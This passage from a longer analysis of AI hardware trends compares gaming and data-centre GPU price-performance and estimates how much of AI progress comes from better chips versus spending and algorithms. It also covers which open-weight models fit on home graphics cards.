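Number formats can't get much smaller, so Dally hopes to make the remaining bits more accurate. One idea is to store the logarithm of each number. With 4 bits, the largest rounding error is about 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for an ordinary floating-point format. Logarithms also simplify multiplication, which becomes addition, but they make addition harder. Better formats could let developers use 4 bits where they now need 6 or 8, but they can't provide another 32-fold gain.

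Specialised instructions can also bring little further improvement. Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally says this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process. A single multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95 percent of the energy used to go to overhead. One tensor-core instruction does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, which cuts the overhead to about 21 percent. In the Singapore lecture, he put the overhead at about 11 percent for current chips, so removing all of it would make them at most about 12 percent more efficient.

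Manufacturing can keep improving for a while, although physical limits will eventually stop it. These improvements triple performance in 12 years, which means it doubles only every seven and a half years. Another doubling from sparsity would require networks to work well with about three-quarters of their parameters set to zero, instead of half. Dally said Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" by joining two pieces of silicon. The company could join more, but each extra piece costs money and draws power.

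Even so, Dally expects hardware to become about ten times more efficient through better number formats, sparsity and data movement. He gave no date for this, and as Nvidia's chief scientist he has reason to be optimistic. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, whereas efficiency doubled more than ten times in the 12 years to 2024.

### From the GTX 580 to the RTX 5090

Gaming cards show what ordinary buyers got. The GTX 580 went on sale on 9 November 2010 for $499, according to Smith (2010), in *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580*. The RTX 5090 followed on 30 January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*. The two launches were 14.2 years apart. *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* and HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* give the other figures:

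| | GTX 580 | RTX 5090 | Ratio | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 1.58 | 104.8 | 66 | 2.4 years |
| Memory size | 1.5 GB | 32 GB | 21 | 3.2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 192 GB/s | 1,790 GB/s | 9.3 | 4.4 years |
| Power draw | 244 W | 575 W | 2.4 | 11.5 years |
| Launch price | $499 | $1,999 | 4.0 | 7.1 years |

(AlexNet's two cards were a later version of the GTX 580 with 3 GB of memory.)

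The gain in 32-bit speed comes from more arithmetic units and a higher clock speed. The RTX 5090 has 21,760 units, 42.5 times the older card's 512, and runs them at about 1.56 times the clock speed, which makes it about 66 times faster overall. Per watt, it is 28 times faster, a doubling every three years.

For price-performance, the calculation is

66.3 / 4.0 ≈ 17 times, or 4.05 doublings, and 14.2 / 4.05 ≈ 3.5 years per doubling.

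This comparison uses prices that are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 45 percent between the two launches, so the GTX 580 cost about $725 in 2025 dollars. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts its chart with the same consumer price index because there is no comprehensive price index for AI-specific goods. The adjustment accounts for what else a buyer could have bought with the money.

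Numerical precision affects the comparison much more than inflation does. The GTX 580 had no number format faster than 32-bit. The RTX 5090 can do 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about 1,060 times the older card's 32-bit speed.

| Comparison | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Both cards at 32 bits, prices of the day | 17× | 3.5 years |
| Both cards at 32 bits, adjusted for inflation | 24× | 3.1 years |
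| Lowest precision of each card, prices of the day | 265× | 1.8 years |
| Lowest precision of each card, adjusted for inflation | 380× | 1.7 years |

Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations a second. That figure includes the speedup from sparsity, and using it would double the gains in the last two rows.

People do not always pay the launch price. Legit Reviews' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 GF110 Fermi Video Card Review* (2010) found the GTX 580 listed at $550 to $590 on its first day, and an RTX 5090 can also cost far more than its launch price. At $560 for the GTX 580, the gain in 32-bit performance per dollar is 19-fold instead of 17-fold. With the GTX 580 at its launch price and the RTX 5090 at $3,000, the gain is 11-fold.

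Choosing a very expensive card hardly affects the result. The RTX 5080, released the same day for $999, has a 32-bit speed of 56.3 trillion FLOP/s, 18 times as much per dollar as the GTX 580.

The latest generation improved 32-bit speed by less than the 14-year averages suggest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, the RTX 5090 is 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090 of 2022. But it draws 28 percent more power and its launch price was 25 percent higher, so speed per watt and per dollar barely changed. Nvidia's white paper shows that the lower-end RTX 5070 is only 6 percent faster than the RTX 4070 and draws 25 percent more power.

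The main reason is that Nvidia used the same manufacturing process for both generations, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* points out. Memory improved more, with a third more bandwidth on the RTX 5070 than on its predecessor. The new cards also added support for 4-bit arithmetic, which accounts for much of the increase in their advertised AI speed.

### Why the figures disagree, and which to use

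Much of the disagreement comes from numerical precision and the choice of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with two earlier Epoch AI studies, which cover about 170 devices from several manufacturers and treat tensor cores separately. They find that 16-bit speed grows 62 percent a year, while Epoch AI finds 36 percent. At 32 bits, the figures are 51 and 28 percent. Including tensor cores is defensible because AI developers use them whenever they can, but so is treating them separately, because a sudden gain from a new kind of circuit isn't a steady trend.

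The gap almost disappears for 32-bit speed per dollar, which grows by 31 and 30 percent a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's doubling time of 2.46 years corresponds to 33 percent. The agreement is partly luck, because rising prices offset the boost that TF32 gives the data-centre figures. Still, a doubling every two and a half years is the best starting point for long-range forecasts, because it depends least on one-off changes. It may be optimistic for gaming cards, since their speed per dollar doubled only every 3.1 to 3.5 years between the GTX 580 and the RTX 5090.

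The sales-weighted series is the best one for estimating what AI companies get for their money today, since it follows what they buy. It covers too short a period to support forecasts much beyond the next generation of chips. For a company limited by electricity rather than money, energy efficiency is the better measure.

None of these series measures how fast chips run in practice. The peak figures assume a clock speed that a chip can hold only for a limited time, and they leave out software. Dally's 2023 slides include results from MLPerf, an industry test of how long it takes to train standard networks. The best H100 results were up to 6.7 times faster than the first A100 results from two and a half years earlier, although the H100's peak speed is only 3.2 times higher. Better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster in that period, so software contributed about as much as the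 new chip.

Memory size and bandwidth usually matter more than peak speed for running a chatbot at home. At the prices of the day, the RTX 5090 offered 5.3 times as much memory per dollar as the GTX 580, but only 2.3 times as much bandwidth per dollar. At that pace, bandwidth per dollar doubles about every 12 years.

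## How much of AI progress comes from better chips

A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more computing power each year, while the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold. At these rates, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and most of the growth comes from higher spending. Models also improve because developers find better methods and data, so better chips probably account for only 10 to 20 percent of overall AI progress.

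### How to divide up the growth

The training compute C behind a model equals the money S that its developer spends on computing, multiplied by the number of operations P that each dollar buys:

C = S × P

S is the cost of using the chips during the training run, so a developer can raise it by using more chips or by using the same chips for longer.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, covers both better methods and better training data. If they cut the training compute needed for a given capability to a third, A triples. Multiplying it by training compute gives effective compute, E, as Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026):

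E = C × A = S × P × A

Effective compute is the amount that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older methods.

Training compute depends on chip performance multiplied by spending, which makes it easy to divide the credit wrongly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the training compute of the top language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If chips improved by 49 percent a year throughout, they got about 10 times better, which leaves a 1,000-fold increase in spending. Without better chips, developers would have had a tenth of the compute, so one could say that chips are responsible for 90 percent of the total. But by the same reasoning, extra spending is responsible for 99.9 percent, and the two shares add up to about 190 percent.

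Logarithms avoid this double counting because they turn multiplication into addition. A 10,000-fold increase is four factors of ten. One came from chips and three from spending, so chips get a quarter of the credit. The same calculation works with yearly rates:

share of chips = ln(1.49) / ln(5) = 0.40 / 1.61 ≈ 25%

Logarithms also suit the way AI improves. Training compute has grown exponentially, while Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. This is roughly as expected if each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points.

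### The shares at current rates

Epoch AI separately estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 5.2, roughly consistent with the measured growth of 5.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. Chips then account for 0.40 / 2.71, or about 15 percent, of the growth, spending for 45 percent and algorithms for 41 percent. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, the share from chips falls to 12 percent. The table shows this share for different rates, with training compute growing fivefold. The outer columns use the ends of the 90 percent confidence interval for price-performance.

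| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Chips improve 1.36× | Chips improve 1.49× | Chips improve 1.66× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| 2× | 13% | 17% | 22% |
| 3× | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| 6× | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 10× | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| 20× | 7% | 9% | 11% |

The growth rate of training compute is known more precisely. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold a year, and across that range the 15 percent figure stays between 14 and 16 percent.

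However, the fivefold growth is an average since 2020, while the 49 percent covers only 2023 to 2025. If graphics processors improve at their longer-run rate, doubling every two and a half years, chips account for 17 percent of the growth in compute, or 10 percent of the growth in effective compute if algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. For large models since 2018, Epoch AI finds that these grew by factors of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 a year. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27 percent of the combined growth, more chips for 41 percent and longer runs for 33 percent. Because chip prices have risen, the share for faster chips is larger than it would be if chips were compared by speed per dollar.

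The fraction of peak speed that training runs achieve also rose, by a factor of about 1.1 a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates. This would account for around 7 percent of the growth, but Epoch left it out of the main result because the sample was small.

Data on whole machines lead to nearly the same estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every twelve. At those rates, performance doubles four times in three years while cost doubles three times, so a quarter of the growth comes from better performance per dollar.

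### Better chips and more chips

The number of chips sold has grown greatly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July.

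Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures this capacity in H100 equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

Shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Higher volume accounts for 72 percent of the growth in computing power and more powerful chips for 28 percent.

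The split for the whole market can be calculated from the sales data behind Epoch AI's price-performance series. In constant 2025 dollars, spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Better value accounts for 25 percent of the growth in computing power bought, the same share as for training compute.

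This share changed sharply over the period. Up to the second quarter of 2024, spending rose sevenfold but computing power per dollar rose only 6 percent, so better value accounted for 3 percent of the growth in total computing power. From then until the end of 2025, spending rose 2.2-fold and computing power per dollar 2.4-fold, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Better value accounted for 52 percent of the growth in this second period, or about 45 percent if the best-selling Blackwell chip is measured at 8-bit instead of 4-bit precision. Better chips therefore account for a quarter of the growth only as an average over several years, and in any one year the share can be close to zero or about half.

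AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the performance of a given area of chip will grow 1.35-fold a year and that the total area factories produce will grow 1.65-fold. Together, these would increase capacity about 2.2-fold a year, with better chips accounting for 37 percent of the growth. That is a share of a smaller total, so it is not evidence that chips will improve faster than before.

Frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, partly because the leading companies have been getting a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips did more computation per watt. That gain in efficiency accounts for only about 21 percent of the growth in computing power.

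The other reason is longer training. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If nothing made up for the lost growth, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the share of that growth due to better chips would rise from 25 to 31 percent even if chips improved no faster than before.

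Peak speed also misses some improvements that matter for running models. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure is from a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Both figures describe the same stock of hardware, so the difference comes from the chips and the systems around them rather than from a larger number of chips. Calculations based on peak speed therefore probably understate how much better hardware contributes to running models.

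### How fast algorithms improve

The estimate that training efficiency triples every year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. In his review, Ho gives the estimate a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 times. A later study by Ho found sixfold gains, with a range of 2 to 50 for different families of models. In 2025, a separate group found a threefold gain, with a range of 2 to 40.

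Researchers use two main methods. The first is to pick a level of capability and track how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach it falls. The second is to fit a statistical model that links compute, date and capability. Data is scarce for both, because companies often keep their training compute secret. The first can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

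The second method has a different problem. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, but some are ahead of others. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Some recent estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year among models released from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, better chips account for only 7 to 9 percent of AI progress.

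But as its title indicates, the paper measures catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its larger model's capability with 3 percent of the original training compute. That thirtyfold saving leaves out the compute needed to train the larger model first, and distillation doesn't make the best model better. High catch-up rates therefore make chips' share of frontier progress look too small.

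Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. That puts chips' share of progress at 10 percent, with a range of 7 to 17 percent across the interval. His estimate includes post-training, which has been a major source of recent gains. On some science and mathematics tests, the gains from early reasoning models were roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. One comparison suggests a slower rate. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts that improvement into a gain of two to five times a year.

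*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists two estimates of gains of about threefold a year and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These estimates support each other less than they seem to, because one of the threefold figures is for the cost of training a model and the other is for the cost of running one.

Grace's 2013 review, which Brundage cites, attributed more of the progress to hardware. It found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, so hardware was responsible for half to two-thirds of the progress. At today's rates, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency contributes almost three times as much as better chips. The two results are easier to reconcile if "hardware" means all added computing power, however people obtained it. By that definition, algorithms now contribute 68 percent as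 much as hardware at threefold gains and 111 percent as much at sixfold gains. The older two-way comparison mainly leaves out spending.

### Gains that depend on more computing power

So far, the calculation has treated algorithms and computing power as separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining small language models without various inventions of the past decade and measuring how much more compute they needed.

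Most inventions mattered surprisingly little, and few saved more than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM, a type of recurrent network, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. Earlier research had estimated the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times.

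Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute developers used in 2017 gave an advantage of about 77 times.

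The second gain that depended on scale came from changing how developers split compute between larger models and more data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. Two years later a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that size and data should grow together. Following the older rule wastes little compute in small models, but the waste grows with model size.

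Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at 2023 levels of compute. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the new rule a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may have come from two old ones, whose benefits grew as developers spent more on compute.

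This would increase the credit due to chips. Suppose a fraction s of the yearly algorithmic gain happened only because training compute grew. Chips are responsible for a quarter of that growth, so they should also get a quarter of the gain it caused. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year,

share of chips = 25% × (1.61 + 1.10 × s) / (1.61 + 1.10)

The share is 15 percent if none of the gain depended on compute, 20 percent if half did and 25 percent if all of it did.

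Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes it possible to estimate s. It uses an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, in which algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold in total from 2017 to 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. By these figures, s is about 46 percent and chips are responsible for 19 percent of the growth in effective compute.

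There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but the conclusions are about models trained with 10²³. Ho describes this as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The numbers also depend on the baseline, because progress since 2017 looks very fast compared with an LSTM but much slower compared with an early transformer, which already had most of the benefits of scale.

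The experiments also leave out most of the effect of better training data. Ho suspects that better data explains much of recent progress. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often computer-generated text, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data. He notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale. If he is right, s has probably fallen, along with the indirect credit that chips deserve.

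### Experiments and extra spending

Brundage noted that faster hardware can speed up research even when the resulting methods would work at any scale, because researchers can try more ideas. This increases s in the formula above, because some methods would have appeared later if experiments had been more expensive.

The size of the effect depends on how large the experiments have to be. If small ones are enough, chips that provide 49 percent more computing per dollar let a laboratory run 49 percent more of them for the same money. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago group and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If experiments must grow along with frontier models, better chips mostly keep research from slowing down.

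Cheaper computing also encourages people to buy more of it, so S partly depends on P. Economists measure this effect with the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same amount and get 1.49 times as much computing power, so chips are responsible for 25 percent of the growth in training compute. At an elasticity of 2, they buy 1.49², or 2.2 times as much, and chips' share rises to 50 percent. The elasticity is hard to measure because AI companies had other reasons to spend more, such as competition and the success of ChatGPT. Better algorithms also encourage spending, so chips are not responsible for all of the increase.

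If chips had stayed as they were in 2020 and spending had grown as it did, training compute would have grown 3.4-fold a year. It would have taken 7.6 years to grow 10,000-fold instead of 5.7, a delay of about two years. If chips had improved but spending had stayed the same, it would have taken 23 years. The two-year estimate is probably too low, because companies would have needed about ten times as many of the old chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them, and might well have built less.

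The method can't divide the credit for a single new model. For example, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Training compute fell while chips improved, so there was no growth to divide into percentage shares.

### The falling price of a test result

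Prices give a partly independent check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the cost of running a model to reach a given score on standard tests fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token, and concentrates on models that had either a better score or a lower cost than any before them.

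To isolate the effect of algorithms, they used only open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided out a yearly improvement in chips of 1.43 times. Their figures imply the following split, with shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Test | Total fall in cost per year | Better chips | Better algorithms | Competition and other effects |
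|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 1.43× (21%) | 3.2× (70%) | 1.2× (9%) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 1.43× (15%) | 3.3× (48%) | 2.5× (37%) |

The figure of 1.43 appears to come from a small error. The cited source reports a 30 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar, which was treated as a 30 percent fall in cost. With 1.3 instead, the gain from algorithms would be about 3.6 times on both tests, and with the more recent 1.49, about 3.1 times. Both figures still support the conclusion that algorithms matter more than chips.

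Counting only models that set a new standard affects the result much more. When the researchers included every open-weight model with a GPQA-Diamond result, costs fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than the improvement in chips alone. The threefold gain applies to the models that offer the best value, and a typical new model may show no gain at all.

These costs are also for running a model, and training costs may behave differently. While any given score became cheaper, the cost of getting the best available score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the progress among the best-value models came with higher spending per test. Buyers of the most capable models, like developers, have got much of their improvement by paying for more computation.

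### Consumer products and data-centre designs

All 24 chips in Epoch AI's price-performance series are data-centre accelerators, so consumer products contribute nothing directly to the 49 percent yearly improvement. They could only have contributed indirectly, through technology they share with data-centre chips.

Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains over 12 years gives a rough idea of how much that could be. Smaller number formats and specialised instructions provided 8.6 of the 12.2 doublings in speed. Nvidia developed these mainly for neural networks, and put tensor cores in a data-centre chip before gaming cards. Another doubling came from joining two pieces of silicon, a design its gaming cards still don't use. Better manufacturing, which clearly benefits both gaming and data-centre chips, provided 1.6 doublings, or 13 percent of the total.

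Even if gaming cards got all the credit for manufacturing, they would account for 13 percent of the chips' 15 percent share, or about 2 percent of yearly AI progress. This estimate is generous because phones and servers use the same manufacturing processes, and approximate because Dally measured speed per chip, not speed per dollar.

Some of the gains come from companies other than Nvidia. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for about 5 percent of the spending in Epoch AI's data but about 11 percent of the computing power. Both are data-centre designs that don't descend from graphics chips. They look like better value partly because Epoch AI's prices for them leave out the designer's profit.

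Chips' share of yearly growth doesn't include the technology that the growth started from. AlexNet's designers trained it on consumer graphics cards, and Nvidia's accelerators still use the basic parallel design and CUDA software that the company first sold to gamers. This earlier technology made today's chips possible, but it no longer adds to the yearly rate of improvement.

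## Which AI models home computers can run and train

In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that a single gaming card could run models about as good as the best in the world had been 6 to 12 months earlier. Companies had trained the models that run on gaming cards in data centres and published the parameters, so home users only had to download them. Even millions of home computers working together could not train a comparable model with current methods.

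### How far home models trailed in 2025

Epoch AI looked for the best open-weight models that would fit on Nvidia's top gaming card of the time, first the RTX 4090 and then the RTX 5090. It fitted a straight line to their scores by release date and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines:

| Measure | What it is | Average lag |
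|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier.

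The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The longer lag on LMArena fits that warning, because voters there ask their own questions, which are harder to prepare for. Developers can still tune a model to write in a style that voters like. Home models were catching up on LMArena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

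### How large a model fits on a card

To work out how much of a card's memory a model needs, Epoch AI adds up three things:

VRAM needed = parameters + stored results + overhead

At 4 bits, each parameter takes up about 0.54 bytes. The stored results, called the KV cache, are intermediate results for every token so far, which the model keeps so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, and another 2 GiB for the software. (A gibibyte, or GiB, is 1.074 billion bytes.)

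It takes the RTX 4090's 24 GB as 22.4 GiB. Subtracting 8.6 GiB leaves 13.8 GiB, or 14.8 billion bytes, and

14.8 / 0.54 ≈ 27 billion parameters.

The RTX 5090's 32 GB leaves room for about 42 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to 40 billion.

Models that reason before answering write much longer texts. At 20,000 tokens, the KV cache grows to about 15 GiB. The RTX 5090 then has room for only 25 billion parameters and the RTX 4090 for 11 billion, so many of the models in the study would no longer fit.

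But the allowance for the cache is too high for most recent models, in which groups of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that look back at earlier tokens) share their stored results. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, one of the models in the study, has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At one byte each, 8,192 tokens take up

64 × 2,048 × 8,192 ≈ 1.07 billion bytes, or 1 GiB.

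Even 20,000 tokens need only about 2.4 GiB. The table shows how much difference this makes, using the same 2 GiB for software:

| Card memory | 6.6 GiB cache | 15 GiB cache | 1 GiB cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | Nothing fits | Nothing fits | 9 billion |
| 12 GB | 5 billion | Nothing fits | 16 billion |
| 16 GB | 13 billion | Nothing fits | 24 billion |
| 24 GB | 27 billion | 11 billion | 38 billion |
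| 32 GB | 42 billion | 25 billion | 53 billion |

These limits are still slightly low. Graphics memory comes in binary sizes, so a card sold with 32 GB has almost 32 GiB, about two GiB more than Epoch AI's conversion gives.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, from spring 2026, takes up 14.6 GB at 4 bits and just fits on an RTX 4090, by Epoch AI's calculation. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from the same spring, takes up 16.7 GB. With a 6.6 GiB cache it needs an RTX 5090, but with a cache of 1 or 2 GiB it also fits on an RTX 4090.

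Storing each parameter in 4 bits, a form of quantisation, reduces accuracy somewhat but usually makes the best use of limited memory. In *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022), Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer compared models of many sizes at different precisions. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits nearly always did better than a smaller one at 8 or 16. At 3 bits, the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of the extra parameters.

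A home user can exceed these limits by keeping some parameters in the computer's main memory. This slows the model down, but less so for mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI left this option out and thinks including it would shorten the lag modestly.

### An estimate for 2026

That study's data end in August 2025, and no update has been published. Epoch AI has since used its capabilities index to score Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash is a hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits the parameters take up 18.9 GB, so the model would fit on an RTX 5090.

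The home model scored 144.9 on the index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the frontier had passed the home model's level at least ten months earlier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model available in late February 2026, scored 156.6. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so that lead of nearly 12 points also equals about ten months of progress.

This lag is within the range Epoch AI found in 2025, but the estimate is based on one model with an uncertain score. The score's uncertainty range runs from 141, slightly below o3-mini's level in January 2025, to 151, slightly above GPT-5's level that August, so the true lag could be about 6 to 13 months. The score is also for the version that runs on Alibaba's servers, and a 4-bit copy on a home computer would probably do slightly worse.

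### Open models too large for a gaming card

News reports often give a shorter lag of about four months, which is for open-weight models of any size. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index. The gap grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher than the older frontier model.

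The best of these models are far too large for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the top open-weight model in that period, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 540 GB at 4 bits. Seventeen RTX 5090s could hold them, with hardly any room left for the cache. The smaller Qwen 3.5 Plus has 397 billion parameters and would need seven cards.

Most people can use models of this size only through a company that runs them on its servers.

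About 70 percent of the home user's disadvantage seems to come from being limited to open-weight models, and only about 30 percent from being limited to one gaming card. In late February 2026, the best open-weight model of any size, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2, which was 8.4 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.3 points ahead of Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Small models may look better on public tests than they are, so the 30 percent is probably too low. Epoch AI notes that large open models also tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. Both would make the real gap longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results on tests that developers are less likely to have tuned for. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity and by about seven months in reasoning about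 photographs of furniture assembly.

### What gaming PCs can run

Very few people own a card like the RTX 5090. Epoch AI put its price at under $2,500 in 2025, but a year later the cheapest one in the United States cost $9,400, according to УНІАН's *Steam розкрив, на яких відеокартах грають користувачі у 2026 році* (2026). The most common card in the November 2026 Steam survey was the RTX 5070, according to DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026). It has 12 GB of memory.

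The survey's memory figures changed a great deal during the year:

| Card memory | November 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 33% | 27% | 35% |
| 12 GB | 19% | 13% | 21% |
| 16 GB | 8% | 26% | 17% |

The first column comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* (2025), and the last from IT之家. The October figures come from Gerke's *RTX 3060 erobert sich den ersten Platz von der RTX 5070 zurück* (2026). Gerke attributes that month's changes mainly to a nine-point drop in the share of users with Steam set to simplified Chinese. But in November that share fell by less than a tenth of a point, so a change in language mix cannot explain why the 8 GB group grew by eight points.

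A change in how Valve counts is more likely. Early in the year, PC Gamer (2026) reported that Valve had fixed an error in the memory figures for some cards. For machines with several graphics processors, Valve had also started to record the one with the most memory. Integrated graphics can usually borrow about half of the main memory. If the survey counted this borrowed memory, as HotHardware suspected, a PC with 32 GB of main memory and an 8 GB card would have appeared as a 16 GB machine. The November figures are much closer to those of a year earlier and are probably more accurate.

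In November, 2.3 percent of machines had 24 GB of graphics memory, and cards with 32 GB were rarer still a year earlier. Even allowing for errors in these figures, no more than a few percent of gamers could run the models in Epoch AI's study the way the study assumed. More than half have 8 or 12 GB, enough for a model of about 9 to 16 billion parameters with a small cache.

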